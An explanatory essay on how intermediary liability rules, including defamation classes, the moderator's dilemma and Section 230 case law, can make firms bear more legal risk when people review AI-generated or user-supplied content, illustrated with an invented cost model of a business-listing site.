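# How intermediary liability rules can penalize human oversight of automated systems

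## Who answers for a published statement, and how checking it changes the cost

Intermediary liability law determines when a firm must answer for unlawful material that someone else supplied. An intermediary is a firm that carries, hosts or displays such material, such as an internet provider, a social network or an online marketplace. Courts and legislatures developed most of the rules for newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies, and began extending them to the internet in the early 1990s. Several of these rules make a firm more liable for a statement once a person at the firm has read, approved or selected it. Software now writes and sorts much of what firms publish, so under these rules a firm may face less legal risk if it lets a machine publish unsupervised than if it pays someone to check the material.

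Suppose a website that lists local businesses uses a language model, a program trained to write text, to turn customer reviews and public records into 100,000 short summaries, one for every plumber, dentist and restaurant in a region. Most are fine, but a few contain damaging falsehoods, such as that a dentist lost her license, when the board had disciplined someone else of the same name, or that a restaurant failed an inspection it had passed. The owner considers hiring people to approve each summary before it is published. Fewer falsehoods would reach readers, but the owner's lawyer might still object, depending on how the law classifies the site and whether a reviewer's approval would change that classification.

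### Publishers, distributors and conduits

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, bases a firm's liability on its control over the words. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a statement as if it had made the statement itself, even when the words came from a reader or an advertiser. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the unlawful statement. A conduit, such as a telephone company, is ordinarily not liable for what its customers say, because it neither reads nor selects their messages.

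The practical reason for treating newspapers more harshly than bookshops is that a newspaper can more easily check its contents. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) follows that reasoning to online services. In 1991 a federal court in New York compared the online service CompuServe to "an electronic, for-profit library", partly because the company exercised no editorial control over the forum in dispute. Four years later a New York state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because Prodigy moderated what users posted. Congress overrode that result in 1996 for material that users supply.

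Conduit status fits few websites. Keller (2018), in *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts it for internet providers but warns against extending it further. A knitting forum selects content by topic, and a social network that removes lawful but offensive posts is also selecting content, so both would lose protection if the law required them to be passive. Keller is a former Google lawyer and says she is very wary of changing these laws, but the knitting example is valid regardless of who offers it.

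The business-listing site doesn't fit well into any of the three classes, because no outsider wrote the summaries. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) suggests that courts will probably distinguish generating content from moderating or curating it. If they do, the site may be liable as the author whether or not anyone checks the summaries. The calculation below works for any of the classes because it requires only the probability that the firm pays.

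Liability rules also differ in what a victim has to show about the firm's conduct, which matters at least as much to an owner thinking of hiring reviewers. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, which lawyers usually call negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under knowledge-based liability, it pays only if it knew of the unlawful item, or in some versions should have known, and failed to act.

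Lefouili and Madio (2022) point out in *The economics of platform liability* that a negligence standard requires somebody to define reasonable care, which can be hard to do case by case, and then requires the victim to prove that the firm fell short of it. Under a knowledge standard, as Keller describes it, the difficulty is deciding what counts as knowledge. If a bare accusation is enough, firms will delete lawful speech to be safe, but if knowledge is practically impossible to prove, they need not remove anything.

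In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in obscenity cases, reasoning that a bookseller who is liable even without knowing a book's contents "will tend to restrict the books he sells to those he has inspected". The Court thus expected strict liability to increase human checking and reduce the number of books on sale, whereas the worry about penalized oversight is that liability rules discourage checking.

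The two distinctions overlap only partly. Distributor liability is a form of knowledge-based liability. Publisher liability for defamation was traditionally close to strict, but American constitutional law now requires some degree of fault in most cases. The turning point was *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Keller notes that the words at issue came from paying advertisers rather than the newspaper itself.

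### What a person can check, and when

"Human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop a system's output before it takes effect. Firms also use people after the output takes effect. The two uses should be distinguished because they leave different evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer.

In human pre-approval, a person decides whether each text may go out or each action may go ahead. This gives the best chance of preventing harm, but if a statement is later disputed, an employee of the firm has already read and approved it. With sampling, reviewers read a small share of outputs, often after publication, to estimate how often the system goes wrong. The firm then knows its error rate, but nobody has read most of the outputs. Review after complaints starts only when someone objects, and the complaint itself may already have given the firm knowledge of the problem,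 whatever the reviewer does next. In live monitoring, a person watches outputs as they happen and can step in, but usually has only seconds to decide and little chance to look anything up.

Which of these a firm can use depends mostly on whether there is time to check a finished text before anyone relies on it. There is for articles, advertisements and stored summaries like the listing site's. Each is also written once and read many times, so one check serves every later reader. If a thousand people read a summary, a 33-cent review costs about a thirtieth of a cent per reader.

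A bank customer who asks a live chatbot about a fee expects an answer in seconds, and the reply serves only that customer. A person who had to approve every reply would more or less be answering the customer himself. The bank can still sample replies, review complaints, monitor some chats live, and approve in advance the documents the chatbot draws on. So the absence of pre-approval for a chatbot's replies is, by itself, weak evidence that liability discouraged a firm from using human reviewers.

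AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or placing orders, fall in between. A firm can require a person's approval before the agent makes a payment or deletes anything, and let it read and search freely. Approving every step would pose the same problem as approving every chat reply, since an agent may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to understand one.

### The arithmetic of approval

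The owner's decision reduces to a short calculation. Let N be the number of outputs, p the share of them that are unlawful, d the share of unlawful outputs that review catches, and c the cost of reviewing one output. Let L be the average payment when the firm has to pay. The law affects the decision through two probabilities. Let q0 be the chance that the firm pays for an unlawful output that nobody reviewed, and q1 the chance that it pays for one that a reviewer approved. Each combines the chances that a victim notices, pursues a claim and succeeds.

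Cost without review = N·p·q0·L

Cost with review = N·p·(1−d)·q1·L + N·c

Ignoring reviewers' wages, review lowers the firm's expected liability only if (1−d)·q1 is less than q0. If reviewers miss one unlawful item in five, review raises that liability only when approving an unlawful item makes the firm more than five times as likely to have to pay for it.

The figures in this example are invented. The site publishes 100,000 summaries, of which 500 (0.5%) are unlawful. Reviewers catch 80% of those. When the site has to pay for an unlawful summary, it pays $50,000 on average. Without review, the chance that it has to pay for any one unlawful summary is 0.1%, because a site that resembles a distributor is hard to sue successfully. If a person approved the summary, the chance rises to 1%.

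Without review, the owner expects to pay $25,000. Review reduces the number of unlawful summaries from 500 to 100, sparing 400 businesses a damaging falsehood, but it doubles the owner's expected payments to $50,000. Reviewers would have to catch more than 90% of the unlawful summaries to bring the expected payments below $25,000.

Now suppose the site is exposed to liability even without review, so that q0 is also 1%. Review then cuts expected payments from $250,000 to $50,000, a saving of $200,000, so it pays for itself at any cost up to $2 a summary. The two cases differ only in how a firm that does not review is treated.

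Whether q1 exceeds q0 depends on the legal rule. Under pure strict liability the two are equal. The firm pays for an unlawful item whether or not anyone reviewed it, so checking isn't penalized, and each item a reviewer catches saves the firm money. Under negligence q1 could be lower than q0, since a serious review process is evidence of care, though a reviewer who approved 400 summaries an hour might be evidence of carelessness. The risk that checking will increase liability comes from rules that base liability on knowledge, and from rules that move the firm from one class to another because it exercised control.

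A change of class can increase liability much more than the formula suggests, because it may extend beyond the items somebody read. Suppose the owner has people check only a 1% sample, and a court treats this as proof of editorial control over the whole site. The sample contains about five unlawful summaries, and the reviewers remove four. The other 496 now each carry a 1% chance of payment, and expected liability rises from $25,000 to $248,000. Lawyers call this the moderator's dilemma. When imperfect checking brings more liability than no checking, a firm does best to check everything perfectly or not check at all.

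The table compares these cases and adds one in which approval leaves the risk unchanged. All figures are invented and exclude wages.

| Arrangement | Chance of paying per unlawful summary published | Unlawful summaries published | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.1% | 500 | $25,000 |
| Full review; approval raises the risk | 1% | 100 | $50,000 |
| Full review; approval leaves the risk alone | 0.1% | 100 | $5,000 |
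| No review; exposed from the start | 1% | 500 | $250,000 |
| Full review; exposed from the start | 1% | 100 | $50,000 |
| 1% sample; whole site changes class | 1% | 496 | $248,000 |

If approval raises the legal risk enough, the incentive against review is strongest for the summaries that most need it. Some summaries mention crimes or lost licenses, and perhaps one in ten of those is unlawful. Under the first set of figures, such a summary carries $5 of expected liability if nobody reviews it and $10 if a reviewer approves it. The owner would do better to drop or publish the riskiest summaries unread than to pay for a careful but fallible review.

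Wages alone can make review unprofitable. Suppose a reviewer costs $20 an hour and spends one minute on each summary, which makes c about 33 cents and the whole job about $33,000. Suppose also that the law has a status-neutral rule, under which checking does not change the firm's legal category, so q1 stays at 0.1%. Review then saves $20,000 in expected payments and costs $33,000. The owner hires no one, even though the rule does not penalize review. If the site is exposed from the start, by contrast, the $2 a summary would pay for six minutes of a reviewer's time.

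This gives a way to test the claim that liability leads firms to stop using human reviewers. A penalty on review can change a firm's decision only where review would have been worth paying for without the penalty. On the low-risk figures, and counting only liability, review is worth paying for if it costs less than 20 cents a summary, which covers about 36 seconds of reading. If review costs more than that, a firm that publishes summaries unchecked is responding to wages and volume rather than to the penalty.

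### What the sum leaves out

A site also loses customers when its summaries are wrong, and many of the errors that annoy them, such as false opening hours, are lawful. The penalty on checking matters more when review also raises revenue. Suppose each reviewed summary brings in an extra 30 cents. Under the status-neutral rule, review is then worth 50 cents an item to the owner, 30 cents in revenue plus 20 cents in avoided liability, so the owner hires a reviewer at 33 cents an item. Where approval raises the chance of payment to 1%, the 30 cents must cover both 25 cents of added liability and the reviewer's wages, so the owner does not hire. The penalty is therefore most likely to change the decisions of firms that have a commercial reason to check, and it has little effect on firms that never intended to.

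Legal fees can reverse the result. Grimmelmann (2018) wrote in *To Err Is Platform*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that paying judgments in lost cases and paying lawyers in won cases "both get expensive quickly". Suppose that 2% of unlawful summaries bring a claim that costs $5,000 to answer, win or lose. That adds $50,000 without review and only $10,000 with it, bringing the totals to $75,000 and $60,000. Before wages, review is then cheaper even with the penalty. But review could also raise legal fees, if a reviewer's approval sends to trial a case that a judge would otherwise have dismissed early.

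Expected values also don't show the spread of outcomes. On the first set of figures, the chance of making at least one payment is about 39% without review and 63% with it. A large company can absorb that risk, but a small one might buy insurance. The cost of that insurance would depend on whether the insurer treats human review as a precaution that earns a lower premium or as a fact that makes claims harder to defend, and the formula doesn't account for this.

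The catch rate d isn't fixed either. Some falsehoods can't be detected from the content alone. Grimmelmann gives the example of a video that accuses a former spouse of neglecting a child. The person who posted it knows whether the accusation is true, but YouTube would need a detailed investigation to find out. Similarly, a reviewer with one minute can see that the dentist's summary mentions a lost license, but not that the license belonged to somebody else. Catching more falsehoods costs more per item, so for a firm that could escape the penalty by catching over 90%, the last few percentage points may cost more than all the earlier ones.

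Reviewers also reject summaries they should approve. If they rejected 2% of the lawful ones, nearly 2,000 businesses would drop off the site. The owner would bear a small part of that loss, and the businesses and their potential customers would bear the rest.

### What economists find about the incentive to check

Published models of platform liability are more detailed than this calculation, but most cover marketplaces and social networks that host other people's material, not text generators. These theoretical models describe what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions and don't measure what firms have done. Their conclusions have much in common.

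One point of agreement is that firms do some checking even without a legal threat. Lefouili and Madio give commercial reasons for this. A marketplace that expects buyers to come back has reason to remove fakes that disappoint them, and a video site aimed at families has reason to moderate because viewers and advertisers want it. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model moderation as a marketing tool that enlarges a platform's user base, and find that the best policy depends on the platform's revenue model. Better moderation technology benefits a platform funded by subscriptions, but does not necessarily benefit one funded by advertising. A firm's revenue model may therefore explain why it fails to invest in checking.

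These private motives give a platform little reason to count harm to outsiders, such as a brand owner who does not sell on the site or a person whom its users defame. The dentist in the example is also an outsider. Lefouili and Madio add that even users have little leverage when they cannot easily leave, and that some buyers like cheap imitations. Spier and Van Loo base their case for more liability on the same weak incentive to protect outsiders. They add that many of the people who cause the harm cannot pay for it, so a lawsuit could change only the platform's behavior. They think automated monitoring has made prevention feasible. In their view, concern about deterring useful services should affect the size of damages and the choice between strict and fault-based liability, but should not rule liability out.

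In these models, more liability generally leads to more checking, but the firm may also delete lawful material in doubtful cases or pass the cost on in fees. Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, find that making a marketplace liable for infringing goods increases its screening but can reduce innovation by the brand owners the rule is meant to protect, if the marketplace raises its commission in response. Too little liability puts a site that pays reviewers at a disadvantage against sites that do not. In the model in *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018), minimal liability for copyright infringement favors infringing platforms over responsible ones.

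When liability depends on knowledge, however, a stricter rule can lead to less checking. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, examined the European rule of the time, which exempted a host that did not know about illegal material and removed it promptly once it did. A host that searches will find more, and each find creates a risk of liability if the host fails to deal with it properly, so it may prefer not to search. Lefouili and Madio make the same criticism, and the EU's later Digital Services Act added a protection for voluntary checks. Buiten and colleagues prefer a negligence standard, with the required care depending on the kind of material and the harm it does.

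Buiten and colleagues apply their argument to software as well as to human reviewers. If an automated filter examines an item and wrongly passes it, the platform may be liable on the ground that it knew about the item, so it will tend to delete too much. A knowledge rule would push firms from people toward machines only if courts attributed knowledge to a firm more readily when an employee read an item than when a program scanned it. If courts treat the two alike, the rule discourages both, and the choice between them depends on price and accuracy. Buiten and colleagues judged in 2019 that software could not fully replace human judgment in detecting illegal material. Detection software has improved a great deal since, so it has probably become cheaper relative to human review even where the law has not changed.

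*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) contains the model closest to the listing site's problem. The platform in it knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and can leave the item up, take it down, or pay to investigate. Both the moderator's dilemma and overmoderation appear in the model, which Grimmelmann and Zhang use to compare rules from blanket immunity to strict liability. They assume that investigation always reveals whether an item is harmful. The calculation above allows for reviewers missing harmful items, and most of the listing site's trouble comes from that difference. If reviewers missed nothing, (1−d) would be zero, and no increase in q1 could make approval add to the firm's liability.

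Human reviewers have limited time, so work piles up. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) studies the division of liability with a queueing model, in which cases arrive at random and a fixed number of staff handle them. It starts from the premise that earlier work on contracts and incentives rarely allowed for congestion. With pre-approval, the cost per item rises as the queue lengthens, because everything in the queue is late. The listing site can let summaries wait overnight, but a firm whose agent stops for a person before each purchase has to staff for its busiest hour or accept late purchases.

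## Publisher status, the moderator's dilemma and Section 230

In the worst case for the business-listing site, checking a 1% sample made it liable for every summary it published. A New York trial court treated the online service Prodigy in a similar way in 1995. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what other people write. That protection has generally survived even when a person at the firm selected the offending item. Since 2024, though, some federal judges have treated a platform's choices about what to show as grounds for holding it liable, which reopens the question of whether a firm can lose its protection by checking.

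### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. Its journalism forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcasting. In 1990 *Rumorville* called a rival service a "new start-up scam", and the rival sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc*, Judge Leisure (1991) ruled for CompuServe without a trial. The newsletter's publisher loaded each issue directly into CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it at once, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. Leisure thought it no more feasible for CompuServe to examine everything it carried than for a bookshop to do so. CompuServe would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements, and the plaintiffs had no specific evidence that it did.

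CompuServe had hired an outside company to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control the contents" of the forum, following standards that CompuServe set. Leisure ruled that the company was an independent contractor and not CompuServe's agent. A firm could apparently have human oversight without a publisher's liability if it hired another company to provide the oversight and let that company work independently.

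Prodigy, an online service with at least two million subscribers, promoted itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Money Talk, its financial bulletin board, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "100% criminal fraud" in a share offering. Stratton Oakmont sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* Justice Ain (1995) ruled before any trial that Prodigy was a publisher of the messages, as a newspaper would have been.

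In the press, Prodigy had itself invited the comparison with newspapers. Its guidelines warned users that Prodigy would remove notes that were harassing, in bad taste or "harmful to maintaining a harmonious online community" once someone reported them. A program scanned every message for offensive language before it appeared. Contractors called Board Leaders enforced the guidelines and could use an "emergency delete function" to remove a note and send its author a prepared explanation.

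Prodigy once had people review every message before posting. It told the court that it had dropped this policy long before October 1994, and that manual review was not feasible with 60,000 messages arriving each day. At one minute a message, that would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Ain complained that Prodigy had produced no documents about the change, but the change would not have changed his ruling, because he considered control editorial even if it was incomplete or came only after a complaint.

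Prodigy gave up human pre-approval before any court had called it a publisher, and its argument about manual review concerned the volume of messages, not the risk of lawsuits. *Cubby* was decided in 1991, so legal advice may have played some part, but nothing in Ain's opinion suggests that it did. The Prodigy case is therefore poor evidence that liability led the firm to stop using human reviewers, even though it is the best-known case about liability discouraging moderation.

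The ruling also gave Prodigy no reason to prefer software to people. Ain found that Prodigy exercised editorial control by using "technology and manpower" to delete messages, according to the opinion as reprinted that month in an email newsletter, Computer underground Digest (1995). If Prodigy had dismissed every Board Leader and kept the scanning program, it would still have been making decisions about content, so the safe course was to delete nothing.

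Ain compared Prodigy with local television stations that apple growers had sued over a CBS *60 Minutes* report. The stations had a contractual right to cut the program, and the West Coast time difference gave them three hours to do so. They had occasionally censored other network shows but had left this one alone, and the court in that case refused to treat them as responsible for it. The stations' unused power to check the program did not make them liable, whereas Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to greater liability.

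Like CompuServe, Prodigy tried to distance itself from its moderators, stating in its contract that Board Leaders were not its agents. But Prodigy required them to post at least 120 notes a month, gave them a 28-page manual and made them enforce its guidelines, and Ain ruled that the leader of Money Talk was its agent despite the contract. Training and supervising moderators presumably makes them better at the job, but here it also helped make the firm responsible for what they did.

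### Would the market pay for control?

Ain anticipated the objection that networks would give up control if it made them liable. He replied that this objection wrongly assumed "the market will refuse to compensate a network for its increased control". Families wanted a supervised service, and Prodigy could charge them for the added risk.

This is more plausible for Prodigy in 1995 than it may sound. Suppose its two million subscribers would each pay an extra dollar a month for supervision, and moderators would cost $20 an hour (both prices are invented). The extra fees would bring in $24 million a year. Spending a minute on each of the year's 22 million messages would cost about $7.3 million, leaving almost $17 million for libel claims and lawyers.

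Parents wanted a service free of obscenity and insults, which a moderator can recognize at a glance. Prodigy would have collected a premium for removing such material, but as a publisher it would also have paid damages for failing to catch false statements about strangers, which a moderator usually can't recognize. Stratton Oakmont's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a Board Leader who deleted the accusations to be safe might have been deleting a fair warning to investors.

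Ain's answer also depends on the platform having a price it can raise. A free service can charge only its advertisers, and Liu and colleagues' model suggests that advertising gives a platform less reason to invest in moderation than subscriptions do. A competitor that deletes nothing still has less exposure to liability.

Nobody found out how the market would have responded to the ruling. The parties settled, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007), and Section 230 became law within nine months of the decision. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, notes in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019) that the statute passed before courts could develop a body of online defamation law without it. He lists *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999) among the few cases that hint at what that law might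 have looked like. In *Lunney*, New York's highest court held that screening some messages for vulgarity would not make Prodigy the publisher of the millions of messages in which it took no part.

The strongest form of the moderator's dilemma, in which checking some items brings liability for all of them, therefore rests on one trial judge's ruling, and the state's highest court took a narrower view four years later. Many people still believe the incentive exists. In 2019, 53 individuals and 28 organizations signed a set of principles stating that punishing firms for imperfect moderation "will only discourage them from trying in the first place". Goldman (2020) submitted the principles to a Justice Department workshop in *Statement of Prof. Eric Goldman*. The signatories were predicting how firms would behave and offered no measurements.

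### What Section 230 changed

Under Section 230(c)(1), the law may not treat a provider or user of an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". Goldman divides the defense into three parts: the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, such as a website; somebody else must have supplied the information; and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. Prodigy would have met all three for the Money Talk messages, however many other messages its Board Leaders had deleted. The defense doesn't depend on what the defendant knew or whether it checked.

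Section 230(c)(2) deals with the opposite complaint, from people whose material a firm takes down. Part (A) protects a firm's voluntary, good-faith decision to restrict material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material from government censorship. Part (B) covers firms that give others the technical means to restrict such material, such as makers of filtering software. Congress did not specify whether a person or software must remove the material, so removals by either get the same protection.

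The good-faith condition leaves some risk for a firm whose employees make the decisions, because a plaintiff can allege that they had a bad motive. Goldman observes that such allegations make judges reluctant to dismiss a case early, and that defendants therefore prefer (c)(1), where motive is irrelevant. Courts also accept publisher-based protection in disputes over removals. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's claim over its canceled Facebook account. The judges found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had acted as a publisher, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

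Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law, among other exceptions, so copyright follows its own rules. In the early years, the main uncertainty for defamation was whether Congress had abolished distributor liability as well as publisher liability.

*Zeran v. AOL* (1997) settled for most courts whether Section 230 removed distributor liability as well as publisher liability. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with slogans mocking the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He received many abusive calls, including death threats, and complained to AOL repeatedly. His lawyers argued that Congress had removed only publisher liability, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts.

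The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, rejected the argument. It classed distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability and reasoned that liability based on knowledge discourages a service from looking for harmful material. Buiten and colleagues later reasoned similarly about the European rule. By removing liability for knowledge as well as for control, the court let firms look for this material without adding to their risk. The ruling also meant that Zeran could sue only a person he could not identify.

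Some judges now doubt that Congress meant Section 230 to protect platforms so broadly. In 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel wrote that the law "was meant to bring traditional 'distributor' immunity online". Goldman (2024) calls this reading "a bogus meme that will never die" in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*. If the panel's reading prevailed, a firm could be liable for an item that its reviewer had read and wrongly approved, yet still be protected for an identical item that nobody had read.

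### When a person chooses the item

Section 230(c)(1) covers only information provided by someone else, and the statute counts anyone partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A firm might therefore lose the protection if someone who works there selects or edits an item. Three appeals court decisions, all from the period when judges read the statute broadly, required much more than selection before a firm lost the protection.

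Ton Cremers edited an email newsletter about stolen art. A handyman emailed him that a client, Ellen Batzel, had claimed descent from a leading Nazi, and that he believed her paintings were looted. Cremers made small changes to the wording and sent the message to his subscribers. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that neither choosing to publish the email nor lightly editing it made Cremers its author. It sent the case back to determine whether Cremers should have realized that the handyman did not intend the email for publication.

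Judge Gould, dissenting in part, would have protected only those who took no active role in selecting the item. If one more judge had agreed with him, a newsletter that forwarded every email automatically would have been legally safer than one with an editor, and every online firm would have had a strong legal reason not to let people approve individual items.

The Ninth Circuit set out the limits of Section 230 immunity in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a roommate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. The court refused to protect this part of the service against housing-discrimination claims because the site itself had asked the questions and built the filter. It did protect a box in which users could write whatever they liked. The test was whether the site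 had made a "material contribution" to the content's alleged unlawfulness. Under this test, the judges explained, an editor would lose immunity by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit applied that test to a gossip site. Its operator, Nik Richie, and his staff chose about 150 to 200 posts a day from thousands of submissions, and Richie added his own comments. Some posts made sexual accusations about Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional cheerleader. A jury awarded her $338,000. The court overturned the verdict because neither the choice of posts nor Richie's comments, which he added after users had written the accusations, had contributed materially to what made the posts defamatory.

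Richie's staff practiced about as pure a form of human pre-approval as exists, and the site lost no protection because of it. The Sixth Circuit applied the law as a status-neutral rule for material that outsiders write. This rule helps a firm that wants to hire reviewers, but it protects a person who picks the cruelest submission to attract readers as much as one who selects for accuracy.

The test is also riskier for a reviewer who rewrites than for one who approves or rejects. Removing a falsehood is safe, but an edit that accidentally introduces one could make the firm liable for that item, so a cautious lawyer might tell reviewers to reject doubtful text instead of repairing it. Plaintiffs still need facts to support such a claim. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that a California federal judge dismissed a suit against Meta over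 fraudulent investment advertisements in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create them. All of these cases concern material that users or advertisers supplied. Whether Section 230 also covers text that a firm's own AI model writes is a separate dispute.

### Curation as the platform's own speech

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Industry groups challenged them under the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, and three justices dismissed her discussion of platform expression as unnecessary to the result. Kagan did not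 address feeds that respond only to what each user seems to like.

Justice Barrett agreed with the majority but wondered how far the principle extends when software makes the choices. If a platform's managers decide to remove posts that support a particular position and write a program to find them, the program carries out their decision. But they might instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to determine what counts as hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice in that case, and left the question open. In August 2026 a California federal judge partly answered it for recommendations, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms that show users "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

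A platform fighting a state law wants courts to treat its feed as its own speech, but *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) showed that it may lose Section 230 protection as a result. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her family alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of it on her For You page, the app's feed of recommendations. The Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody* that if compiling a feed is the platform's own expression, the recommendation is not information "provided by another", and Section 230(c)(1) does not apply. The judges stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video.

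The Second Circuit, in New York, had ruled the other way in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), treating recommendation as part of distributing what users post. The Third Circuit declined to rehear *Anderson* with all its judges, and TikTok did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the two circuits still apply different rules.

In *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the Third Circuit has created a new moderator's dilemma. Large platforms receive far too much material for people to sort, she writes, so in almost all moderation, software finds and ranks the items that people then examine. If a platform loses its protection by using an algorithm, it can hire many more human moderators or stop moderating some kinds of content. It can also keep the algorithm and recommend only what seems safe, perhaps dropping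 religious videos in case someone calls them extremist, or exercise videos in case they are blamed for an eating disorder. She thinks replacing software with people is unsustainable for any large platform, because people are slower and constant exposure to extreme material harms them.

The reasoning in *Anderson* applies to human curators as well as software. That contradicts this account's claim that the penalty falls on software and pushes firms toward human reviewers, the reverse of the usual worry about oversight. An editor's choice of videos is at least as expressive as an algorithm's, so if TikTok replaced its algorithm with a thousand editors, its feed would be more clearly its own speech. The Third Circuit's rule penalizes curation by anyone, much as Ain's rule penalized deletion by anyone.

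Depending on how courts answer Barrett's question, platforms could be penalized specifically for using human editors. If courts decide that a selection is the platform's expression only when a person made it, a platform in the Third Circuit with human editors would lose Section 230 protection for its recommendations. A platform that left the choice to a language model could argue that it had expressed nothing and keep that protection. It would give up its First Amendment defense, which some firms might accept. This is an inference from two opinions, and neither court ruled on such a case, but it is the clearest way current American doctrine could come to favor removing people from decisions about what to publish.

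The best reply to Huddleston is that promoting an item and removing one are different acts. Prodigy became liable because it had deleted content, whereas TikTok lost its protection because it had allegedly recommended a dangerous video to a child, and deleting the video would have prevented the claim. Section 230(c)(2) still protects good-faith removal. In the Third Circuit, a platform is also exposed to liability for material it recommends whether or not anyone checks it, and in the cost model a firm that is exposed from the start saves money by checking. *Anderson* might therefore lead platforms to have people review material before recommending it to millions of children.

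The strength of this reply depends on whether courts can distinguish removing posts from ranking them. Kagan's reasoning covers both, and every deletion changes the feed slightly. Huddleston would be right if judges extended *Anderson* to any moderated feed, since removing some posts would again make a platform liable for the ones it left up.

She also acknowledges that without Section 230, plaintiffs would still have to prove their case. Courts have rejected attempts to blame a teenager's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song, and she expects many claims about algorithms to fail for similar reasons. But she worries that a small company could go bankrupt defending itself, even if it wins.

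Two Ninth Circuit judges have called for narrower readings of the statute in a suit over Facebook's alleged role in violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Judge Berzon, who had written the *Batzel* opinion, argued in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that her court had stretched the word "publisher" too far by applying it to recommendations. Judge Nelson wanted to restore the traditional distinction between publishers and distributors, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. Nelson's proposal is more worrying for human review because it would matter under distributor liability whether an employee had read the item, whereas Berzon's would expose recommendations to liability however the firm made them. Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, reports that the plaintiffs asked the full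 court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June.

### A defense to liability, not an immunity from suit

Section 230 protects a small firm mostly by ending lawsuits early. Goldman explains that judges can often decide all three parts of the (c)(1) defense from the complaint alone, before the parties start demanding each other's documents. When a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, the value of the protection depends on how soon the firm can appeal.

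State attorneys general, school districts and thousands of other plaintiffs have sued Meta over features of Facebook and Instagram that they allege are addictive to children. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed at once. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Courts make an exception for a right not to stand trial, since an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. The panel concluded that the exception doesn't apply because Section 230 can defeat a claim but doesn't entitle a firm to avoid trial.

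Meta had pointed to a clause stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges read this as a rule about which state laws survive, and noted that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to spare a defendant a trial. They admitted that their court had sometimes used "immunity from suit" loosely. The only other appeals court to decide the question directly, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, had reached the same conclusion. The panel accepted that Congress had acted against decisions that created a "perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content", but did not think this purpose required immediate appeals.

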